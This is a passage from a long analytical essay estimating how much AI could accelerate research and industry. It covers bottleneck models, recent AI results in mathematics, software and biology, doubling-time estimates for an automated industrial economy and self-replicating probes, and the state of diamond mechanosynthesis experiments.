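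These numbers depend on θ, and the evidence for its value is indirect. An earlier study by Jones and a co-author estimated it for hundreds of fields and found a typical value of about −1, but it compared teams of people rather than measuring the effect of adding machines. Jones points out that his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly that much. This supports the idea that bottlenecks are strong but doesn't show how strong. The model describes the first burst of progress, and the speed-up shrinks later if discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out.

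### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues for a much bolder conclusion, that AI will more likely than not bring about a century's worth of technological progress, at the pace of the last hundred years, in under ten years.

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The research effort of AI systems grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold and each unit of computing does about ten times as much.
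2. At some point, probably within two decades, AI systems will together do as much research thinking as all human researchers.
3. Growth then continues. In the cautious scenario it slows to about fivefold a year, which is still about ten-million-fold over the following decade.
4. More effort brings less than proportionate progress, partly because easy discoveries run out and partly because researchers working side by side duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, a century in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years.
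5. Ten million is so far above 600 that even much slower growth would be enough.

Steps 4 and 5 count only thinking, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge. To allow for experiments and equipment, they round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then assume these physical obstacles raise it another tenfold, to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a very wide margin.

They don't derive the tenfold allowance, which rests on the assumption that enough extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. To some extent it can, and they suggest spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful experiments. But under Amdahl's law or Jones's model with strong bottlenecks, extra thinking eventually stops helping, so even a margin of a thousand or a million times makes no difference. If experiments take up 40% of the time and nobody can shorten them, the research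 can be at most 2.5 times faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and heavily simulated parts of biology even if medicine made no progress. The most serious objection to that reply seems to me to be what Jones calls the "double bottleneck", in which slow fields hold back other fields just as slow tasks hold back progress within a field. If half of all fields advance 100 times faster and the other half no faster than before, the ordinary average speedup is about 50 times, but the harmonic mean, which reflects this kind of bottleneck, is just under 2.

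The right average depends on what is being measured. The ordinary average is reasonable for counting new ideas, and by that measure the forecast of a century of progress in a decade might well come true. The harmonic mean is a better fit for a goal that needs several things to work together. Jones gives the example of long life in good health, which requires dealing with cancer, heart disease, dementia and much else, because the failure of any one organ system can be fatal.

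### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so AI should speed it up more than almost any other field. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026. The rise shows that AI systems have improved very quickly, but because the problems have known answers, it doesn't show how much sooner mathematicians now learn something new.

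New results are better evidence. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company judged significant. The average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's strongest subscription service.

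Nobody has independently verified the collection as a whole. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, and it revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area and found seven relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof.

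If an expert needed a week to check each manuscript, the whole set would take one person nearly 14 years. The thinking took hours, but checking it may take far longer, and checking is now a larger share of the remaining work. Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague could not make sense of a paper on one of his favourite problems.

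This bottleneck is easier to shorten than a slow experiment, because a computer can do much of the checking. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model wrote a Lean proof for every result in an earlier batch. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model spent 88 hours on its claimed solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours formalising and verifying it. People still have to decide whether the statement the computer checked is the one they care about.

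The release can show that the model can solve some open problems, but not how much faster mathematics now moves, because no group of mathematicians worked on the same 4,000 problems for comparison. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on which the model failed, which would at least show what kinds of problem it can't yet do. Another reason the Navier–Stokes timing is uncertain is that two mathematicians who were working on the problem accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies. If they are right, the 88 hours don't include work that people had already done.

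### What happened in software

Software also needs little laboratory work, and it leaves detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It measured their coding activity in commits, which are saved and labelled changes to a program. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the programmer brought the increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

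The gains were smaller closer to the finished product. With all three kinds of tool, the number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, but the number of releases (packaged versions ready for users) rose by only 30%. On four large app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, although most of the marketplaces had more new apps.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so neither can easily replace the other. In Jones's terms this corresponds to θ = −3, a much tighter bottleneck than the −1 he typically uses.

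But reviewing code is also cognitive work, so an AGI that did it as reliably as a good engineer would remove much of this bottleneck without new equipment. The small rise in releases is therefore better evidence about tools that do part of a job than about a system that could do all of it. It also shows why output from one stage, such as lines of code or papers written, is a bad measure of how much sooner a finished product will arrive.

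The study compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. This is a sensible design, and the researchers checked it by applying the same method to ordinary coding tools. But developers chose when to start using AI, and some may have done so because they were about to write a lot of code anyway. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the tool at random. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran one in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks, as the blogger Philipp Dubach recounts. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been 20% faster. The trial was small and used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

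### What happened in the laboratory

Autonomous laboratories, in which an AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out, are the most direct attempt to speed up the experimental part of the formula. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported using one to look for a cheaper chemical mixture for making proteins outside living cells. The system tested about 36,000 mixtures in only six rounds, and the companies reported a 40% fall in cost. The robots ran thousands of tests in parallel within a round, but the rounds had to run one after another because each was planned from the results of the last.

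A trial of this kind can show that the whole loop works and how long each round takes. Measuring how much the AI added would require giving human scientists the same robots and the same number of rounds. The task was also well suited to automation, because each test was quick and had a clear numerical result. Anthropic has opened its own biology laboratory, where it is studying whether AI can control robots with little human help, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*.

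Anthropic's best-known biological result so far came from searching existing data. In September 2026 the company announced that its Claude model had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked it to search a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent then found an unusual repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of them.

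Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. If that means between two weeks and three months, the search went roughly 15 to 100 times faster. This comparison relies on the company's own estimate, since nobody timed a scientist doing the same search. The agents worked nearly 20,000 hours in total, so the calendar time fell because many of them worked at once, and each one may not have been quick.

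Whether Claude found the system independently is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished findings with Claude while using it. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on those findings. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If Mestre is right, the discovery also depended on years of human work that the 21 hours don't include.

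Even if Anthropic is right, the search was the easy part of the research to speed up. The company has not determined what the new system does, and finding out will take experiments. If understanding an enzyme takes four years, including two months to find it in a database, cutting those two months to a day shortens the project by about 4%.

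## Estimating how fast the factories and instruments could be built

Once a design works, someone has to make enough copies of it to matter. If the factories that make the product can also help to make more factories, output can keep doubling, and the time needed is

time = doubling time × log₂(scale needed / scale now)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. Ten doublings multiply output by 1,024, so a thousandfold expansion takes about ten years if output doubles every year and about 40 weeks if it doubles every four weeks.

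An error in the target affects the schedule much less than an equal error in the doubling time. A target ten times larger than planned adds only 3.3 doublings, but if each doubling takes ten times as long as assumed, the whole expansion does too. Most of the effort should therefore go into estimating the doubling time.

The formula is also a quick check on other people's claims. Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* describes a proposed colony of solar-powered robots that would turn desert dirt in New Mexico into more robots and solar panels. The colony would start at the size of a football field, double every six months and, according to the article, could cover the continent in ten years. But ten years allows only 20 doublings, enough to cover about 5,600 square kilometres, roughly the size of Delaware. Covering North America would take about 32 doublings, or 16 years.

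The formula applies only after a first factory works, because until then there is nothing to double. It also applies only to products that help make more of themselves, and most instruments don't. A factory that makes 100 microscopes a year would take a century to make the 10,000 that a brain-scanning project might need, because the finished microscopes don't help make new ones. To go faster, the project would have to build more microscope factories, and how quickly it could do so depends on the industries that supply them.

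### Where the proposed doubling times come from

The most detailed estimates are in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder starts from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He adds data on how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out, then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. He estimates that if robots and computers replaced all the workers and production methods stayed as they were in 2017, physical output would double about once a year.

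Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it makes, and because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Robots would staff them cheaply. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder estimates that output would still double in just over two years if robots and computing were ten times as expensive as in his central estimate and machinery ran only its present hours.

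Doubling in a year is close to the fastest those methods allow. If half the output goes to people instead of new factories, each doubling takes 20 months, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels at today's costs would need nearly two years. Different methods could be faster. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder removes offices and drivers' cabs and brings back production methods from as early as 1947, which used more workers but less machinery per tonne of steel. This reduces the doubling time to four to eight months.

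Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, also estimates that the first doubling of robots would take about a year. It uses two approaches. The first starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces value equal to about half its physical capital. Reproducing that capital would therefore take about two years, and better management by AI might at least halve that time. The second compares the price of a humanoid robot, about $100,000, with the $240,000 of work it might do in a year. This gives five months, which the note lengthens because the robots would also need new factories. The agreement with Binder adds less support than a fully independent estimate would, because Forethought credits him and a collaborator with suggesting the first approach.

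Forethought expects later doublings of the robot population to be faster, because manufacturers find cheaper ways of making things as they make more of them. It guesses that the growth rate will double after every one to five doublings of the population. If the rate starts at one doubling a year and doubles after every three, ten doublings would take a little over five years instead of ten. This assumes the rest of the supply chain improves as fast as the robots.

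Forethought uses animals to estimate the eventual limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so perhaps machines could eventually double in days or weeks too. Denain and Ho at Epoch AI call such comparisons weak evidence, because each side in the argument can choose the one that suits it. A sceptic could cite slow-breeding elephants instead, or the six years that the world's stock of robots last took to double. Reproducing is also easier for a fruit fly than for a robot factory, because the fly eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, whereas the factory has to start from ore.

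### Binder's solar power system

Choosing one product that every factory needs and calculating its limit is more informative. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a solar-powered factory can't double until its panels have collected enough energy to make the panels for the next factory. Binder calculates this limit in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days, which limits how fast an economy running on such panels can grow.

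Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, mainly because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. Binder designs a panel to last one year, since a fast-growing economy gets most of the benefit from a panel within weeks. The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and robots unroll it on the ground and staple it down. It contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, and each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Aluminium lines carry the electricity 1,000 kilometres. Iron-air batteries supply power at night. They charge by turning iron compounds into metal and discharge by letting the metal rust.

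The whole system generates as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. Once Binder includes the energy needed to build the smelters, factories and trucks, and the time each step takes, the shortest possible doubling time is 16 days. Ten doublings would take about 160 days, but the world would run out of land after about eight, when the system would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times present use. Known reserves of caesium and iodine, which the perovskite contains, would run short much sooner, at around 100 terawatts. Binder thinks that iodine could come from seawater and that a design without caesium should be possible.

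Parts of the system are unproven. Nobody yet makes this kind of perovskite cell at scale, and a battery catalyst that would have to last a year has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also relied on an AI model to help design the system and size the factories. But the energy needed is spread over many components, so a mistake about one of them would probably not change the estimate from weeks to years.

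A bigger limitation is that the 16-day figure applies only to electricity. Robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder says they are harder to analyse from first principles. In his model of present-day technology, making energy completely free would shorten the doubling time of the automated economy only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

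### Why real supply chains are slower

According to *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the smallest technological system that can reproduce itself is the entire economy. A factory that makes electric motors needs copper wire, bearings, magnets and control chips, each of which comes from another factory with its own suppliers. A machine that supposedly copies itself must therefore either import the parts that are hard to make or contain much of modern industry.

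Today's economy mostly serves consumers and has too few plants that make machine tools and metals, so it would have to build those before it could expand the other factories. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, electricity output can't double within two years of full automation, even if the economy invests all output beyond present consumption. With realistic construction times, the first doubling takes about four years and the second about two more. If the next eight took a year each, a thousandfold expansion would take 14 years, compared with ten if every doubling took a year.

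Construction delays slow a fast-growing economy more than a slow one. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* shows this with a simple model of capital that reproduces itself. If it would grow at rate r without any delay, then with a delay of τ between making a machine and using it, the growth rate λ satisfies

λ = r × e^(−λτ)

With a delay of six months, an economy that would have doubled every year doubles every 16 months, and one that would have doubled every month takes nearly three and a half months. At that speed, more productive machines help only a little, and shortening the delay helps much more.

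Some delays are physical. Concrete has to set, and an advanced chip spends about 90 days in the factory. Purifying copper requires processing roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, and the final electrical refining takes about a week because a stronger current would make the metal grow in spikes. Binder's solar design uses silicon switches instead of better silicon carbide ones because suitable silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly.

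Other delays depend on people. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder's faster scenarios assume that AGI eliminates regulatory delays, which would depend on governments as much as on technology. Binder argues that regulation could slow an industrial explosion but would be unlikely to stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. This is a good reason to expect some government to agree eventually, but it doesn't show how soon. The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, makes the related objection that the calculations show such growth is possible but give little indication of how likely it is.

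Binder also considers a case where robots can do only 19 out of 20 tasks. People freed from those 19 could all move to the last one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. This depends on most people being able to learn the remaining task, so it doesn't help when the missing input is a machine that only one company knows how to make.

### What AI companies have been unable to buy

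Some of the world's richest companies have run into these limits while building data centres for AI. In 2026, shortages of memory chips, power and grid connections have held them back even though they could afford to pay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use, and a new memory plant takes years to build. Until new plants open, higher prices mostly affect who gets the chips and do little to increase how many are made. Grid connections can also take years, because the electricity company may have to get permission for new lines and substations and then build them.

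These waits overstate how long the equipment takes to make, because part of each wait is a queue. A large power transformer takes about three months to build, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, but customers wait years because manufacturers are still filling earlier orders. More transformer factories would shorten the queue, but manufacturers hesitate to build them because demand might collapse before the new plants pay for themselves. An AGI that could assure them of future orders might remove that hesitation, but the plants would still take time to build.

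Chips are the most disputed case. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* thinks that chip production could well hold back an industrial explosion, because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. Binder is sceptical, since chips make up only a small share of the equipment that a fast-growing economy needs and the economy could invest in them early. But an input can be cheap in total and still be hard to expand. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only one company makes. Another commenter suggests that the problem may be confined to these chips, and that older types would be much easier to make in large numbers. A plan that can run on older chips therefore has a considerable advantage.

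The shortages are good evidence that more money can't greatly expand production within a year or two. They are much weaker evidence about what it could do in ten years, which is long enough to build new memory plants and the factories that make their equipment.

### Probes that copy themselves

The most extreme use of the doubling argument is the plan, mentioned earlier, for settling the whole reachable universe with self-copying probes. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked it out because they wanted to know why no aliens have reached Earth. It has these steps:

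1. Machines set up one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and begin mining the planet.
2. A tenth of the energy goes into throwing material into space, where factories turn half of it into collectors that orbit the sun. Processing and placing each batch takes five years, and the new collectors then power more mining.
3. After 31 years nothing is left of Mercury, most of which disappears in the last four years, and the collectors surround the sun.
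4. The collectors' full output for six hours is enough to launch two fusion-powered probes towards each of about 760 million galaxies, at 80% of the speed of light.
5. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, which builds copies of itself when it arrives.

Growing from one square kilometre to a shell around the sun takes about 55 doublings, so doing it in 31 years means doubling about every seven months. Each doubling can take less time than the five-year delay because sunlight is strong near Mercury. In five years, each square metre of collector gathers enough energy to launch the material for hundreds more.

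The calculation tracks energy, material and the five-year delay. It sets no separate limit on the supply of excavators, furnaces or launchers, because Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can do any task that people can, including building new machines and factories. If that assumption holds, exponential growth makes the other numbers fairly unimportant, as they point out. But if the collectors needed even one kind of chip from Earth, growth would slow to the pace at which Earth's factories could make it.

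The 31 years therefore begin only when machines can run and reproduce a complete industry on another planet. Armstrong and Sandberg do not claim that this will happen soon, and treat self-replicating machines and AI as plausible "over the next few millennia". *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (Muehlhauser, 2014) quotes a version of their conclusion that depends on "certain technological assumptions, such as improved automation", which understates the advance required.

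The six-hour estimate also depends on the replicator weighing only 30 grams, a figure Armstrong and Sandberg chose after considering acorns and other seeds. With a 500-tonne replicator based on a detailed design from 1980, launching the same fusion-powered fleet would take 11,400 years of the collectors' output. That is too long for a plan that people hope to see finished, though still short on the timescale of the universe's history.

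Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) reports that the astronomer David Kipping has since modelled how probes might spread without specifying how they work, partly because assumptions about advanced technology often age badly. His approach avoids the disputed premise, but someone evaluating an engineering proposal has to judge the machinery itself.

### A checklist for industrial proposals

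For any proposed expansion, it is worth finding out:

- **The scarcest input.** Multiply the amount in one unit of the product by the number of units needed, then compare the total with annual world production and known reserves. If the project would use several years of world output, the mines or purification plants have to expand first, and the estimate should include the time that takes.
- **The machine with the longest lead time.** Ask its manufacturer how long the machine takes to build and how long the queue is, because more factories can shorten only the queue. Then check which other machines have to exist before anyone can start building it.
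- **Whether the product can help make itself.** If it can, as a self-copying nanofactory would, use the doubling formula, with the doubling time of the slowest part that the product can't make. If it can't, divide the number of units needed by the number that existing factories make each year, and apply the formula only to the growth of the factories.

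## Atomically precise manufacturing

Many advocates expect atomically precise manufacturing to lead to the other goals, so it is a natural place to start applying the method. Ordinary chemistry mixes reactive molecules in a liquid or gas, where they collide at random. Mechanosynthesis instead positions the molecules mechanically, so that they meet only where the builder wants a bond. Drexler hopes that vast numbers of tiny machines working this way could make objects up to metres in size, including medical devices, lighter spacecraft and better computers.

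A suitable deliverable would be a machine that makes one milligram of diamond-like parts to a published design, with a stated error rate, and can also make the parts for a second machine like itself. Placing a few atoms correctly in a laboratory would not be enough. Copying matters because even a million machines would take far too long to make the milligram.

### What Drexler proposed

Drexler's first proposal, in 1981, was based on proteins rather than diamond. He argued that once engineers could design protein molecules, they could use them to build machinery that positions reactive molecules with atomic precision. Cells already make proteins by reading DNA, so a designer would only have to supply the right gene. The protein machines would then help build a second generation of machines from tougher materials.

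*Engines of Creation* (1986) described for general readers the assemblers that this path would eventually produce. *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's MIT dissertation, is the field's main work of exploratory engineering. It contains calculations for gears, bearings and robot arms made of stiff, diamond-like materials.

Drexler expected such machines to be very productive because a small machine can repeat a motion more often than a large one. If the tip of an arm moves at one metre per second, it can travel the arm's length once a second when the arm is one metre long, and ten million times a second when the arm is 100 nanometres long (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). If both arms handle pieces in proportion to their own size, the small arms process ten million times as much material per second, per kilogram of arm. This is an upper limit, since real machines also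 have to get rid of heat and check for errors. The calculation also does not cover how to make the small arms in such quantities.

### The feasibility dispute

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, named the two best-known objections "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay on a website about cryopreservation, summarises his debate with Drexler. Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that a reaction involves many atoms in a tiny space, with no room for a separate manipulator to control each one. His "sticky fingers" objection was that a tool reactive enough to hold a molecular fragment could not reliably let it go.

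Drexler replied that he had never proposed a finger for each atom. The machine would hold a reactive molecule whose own structure would keep most of its atoms in place. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in cells, support this reply because they join amino acids in the order a gene specifies without gripping each atom. But ribosomes work in water, and the dispute was largely about whether such control is possible without it.

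The "sticky fingers" objection is harder to answer by argument. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the blogger titotal (2023) compares the task to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away. The brick stays on the wall only if the glue on your hand is weaker. Which bond is weaker can differ for each combination of tool, fragment and surface, so a general argument can't settle the objection either way.

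The physicist Richard Jones raised different problems in *The future of nanotechnology*, published in Physics World. At the nanoscale, heat constantly shakes every part, which makes close tolerances hard to keep. Surfaces also attract one another strongly, so moving parts may stick together or create too much friction. He thinks Drexler's rigid machines break no physical law, but considers them the approach least likely to deliver results. Cells have evolved to exploit thermal motion and sticky surfaces, and he would copy them with soft materials.

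How much the shaking matters depends on stiffness. The typical distance that heat moves a part in one direction is

displacement = √(k_B T / k)

where T is the absolute temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and k is the stiffness of whatever holds the part. At room temperature, a support with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre lets the part move about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the length of a carbon-carbon bond. With a support a hundred times softer the figure is 0.2 nanometres, more than a whole bond. Stiff materials can therefore control thermal motion well enough for chemistry, which is why Drexler wanted them.

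Friction is less settled. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have worked on mechanosynthesis since the early 2000s, replied to a later article by Richard Jones that made similar points. Their paper, *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), called the problems research challenges rather than "showstoppers". They pointed out that experimenters had already seen superlubricity between some surfaces, which slide with very little friction because their atoms don't line up. They also proposed sealing the gears inside housings to keep out stray molecules. But nobody has made a diamond gear a few nanometres wide and run it for a year. Friction and wear therefore remain scientific bottlenecks, and they can't be measured in such gears until someone can make them.

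In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed atomically precise manufacturing for the government. It concluded that theorists could calculate the speeds, error rates and efficiency of these systems but could not reliably predict what engineers would achieve, and it recommended funding experiments linked to the theory. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler describes the recommendations as favourable and says they ran against the politics of American science funding at the time. The recommendations supported research but did not endorse his designs.

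### The Nanofactory Collaboration

Freitas and Merkle tried to skip the protein stage and start with diamond. Their Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s, planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, assemble complex structures under computer control, run many assemblers in parallel, and build a nanofactory that could copy itself. According to titotal, they expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. The project never got the funding they wanted, and nearly everyone in it worked on theory.

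One of its papers simulated a tool for putting a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was a small diamond-like cage that held the pair between two germanium atoms, chosen because germanium bonds weakly to carbon. The calculations showed that the pair would readily bond to the surface, but that pulling it back off with the tool required less energy than leaving it behind. In simulations of the motion, the germanium tool failed to deposit the carbon in four of five runs, and a silicon version failed every time. Two tools that touched would also fuse.

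One simulation had put the germanium tool's success rate at 20%, but a later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported 100%. The computational physicist titotal found this surprising but did not feel able to judge it. Only an experiment could show which result is right.

The only experimental team belonged to Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham. He had criticised the proposals in 2004, partly because he couldn't see how anyone would locate one molecular tool with another, but he agreed to try. His group spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few blurred images of the surface. When a microscope tip loses its shape on silicon, pressing it gently into the surface can restore it, but diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to repair the tip on a separate metal sample. Clean, flat diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare. The group switched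 to silicon, where it mechanically flipped pairs of surface atoms between two positions but did not deposit any carbon.

The team needed a way to see the surface and a tool whose structure it knew, so better calculations would not have saved those ten months. In a 2023 review of this history, titotal called research on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead".

### Carbon on silicon

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has since found a way around both difficulties. The Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government fund the work, and Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its main papers.

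A scanning tunnelling microscope normally holds a sharp metal tip about a nanometre from a surface and measures the small electric current that crosses the gap. The current changes steeply with distance, so moving the tip across the surface produces a map of the atoms. The tip can also move atoms, but it is an unreliable tool for chemistry because its user rarely knows how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, and the arrangement can change during an experiment.

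Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed the arrangement. Their moving probe ends in a flat terrace of crystalline silicon, and tall molecules of known structure stand on the surface opposite. Each molecule has a stiff cage, three legs that attach to the surface, and two carbon atoms at the top under a protective iodine atom. As the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the probe. The chemists then use the same molecules as tools to build on the end of the probe. This solves the problem that Moriarty raised in 2004, because the operator can locate each tool from the image it produces.

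They first used the method to pull single hydrogen atoms off the silicon, and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials. Adding carbon came next. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe the procedure, which takes place in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, or about −269 °C:

1. The operator starts with silicon whose spare bonds all hold hydrogen, and uses a voltage to remove two hydrogen atoms. This leaves two reactive sites.
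2. At a safe distance from those sites, another voltage strips the iodine from a tool molecule and exposes its carbon pair.
3. The operator lines up the tool with the sites, turns off the voltage and brings the two surfaces together. Each approach goes 0.05 nanometres deeper than the last, and the operator takes a new image after each one.
4. The carbon bonds to the silicon. As the surfaces separate, the carbon pair breaks away from the tool and settles across the two sites.
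5. A fresh tool molecule takes another image to check the result.

Repeating this procedure produced two four-carbon chains side by side. The team recorded how often each step gave the intended result:

| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
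| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

The team also placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. Single pairs stayed in place for days to weeks. The longest chain so far has four carbon atoms, far fewer than a piece of diamond would need.

These experiments are good evidence against "sticky fingers" as a general law, because the tool held the carbon and then released it more than 300 times. They were also necessary, because calculations alone could not settle where the carbon would stay. The company calculated that the carbon bonded slightly more strongly to the tool than to the silicon, which suggests it should tend to stay on the tool. But the difference was only about 6 kilojoules per mole, within the usual error of such calculations, and in practice the carbon stayed on the silicon about nine times in ten.

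The design of the tool matters as much as the surface. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on silicon without the protective hydrogen. It deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The chemists then shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more firmly. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. When one attempt left a loose silicon atom on the surface, the team removed it with another tool, which they call a preliminary form of error correction.

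### How far to trust the results

All these papers are preprints, published before outside experts have reviewed them. *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (Posch, 2026) is a news article about the carbon work on the technology site Hackaday and does not replace expert review. *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools* (Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, lists the hydrogen paper as submitted for peer review. As of October 2026, there appears to be no journal version of the carbon results and no replication by another laboratory.

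Replication matters more than usual here because every author has worked for the company, which hopes to sell the technology and treats the data as its property, though Blue and colleagues say that academics may ask for data. The team also infers the presence of a carbon pair from how the tool and the surface look afterwards and how well the images match simulations, because the microscope doesn't identify the pair directly.

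MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, made the same carbon pairs by another method, using electrons to strip the hydrogen from small gas molecules already on the silicon. This result makes it more likely that the images show carbon pairs, but it comes from the same company. To repeat the work, another laboratory would need the custom microscope, the silicon probes and the tool molecules. The papers describe these in some detail, so a well-equipped group could try.

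If the results hold up, titotal's verdict is out of date for mechanosynthesis in general. In 2023, titotal wrote that depositing a single carbon pair on a surface had proved too hard. CBN was probably already working on the problem, since its patent on the molecular tools dates from that year, but a survey of published papers would not have revealed this. titotal had allowed that a new imaging technique might revive the field, and that is roughly what happened.

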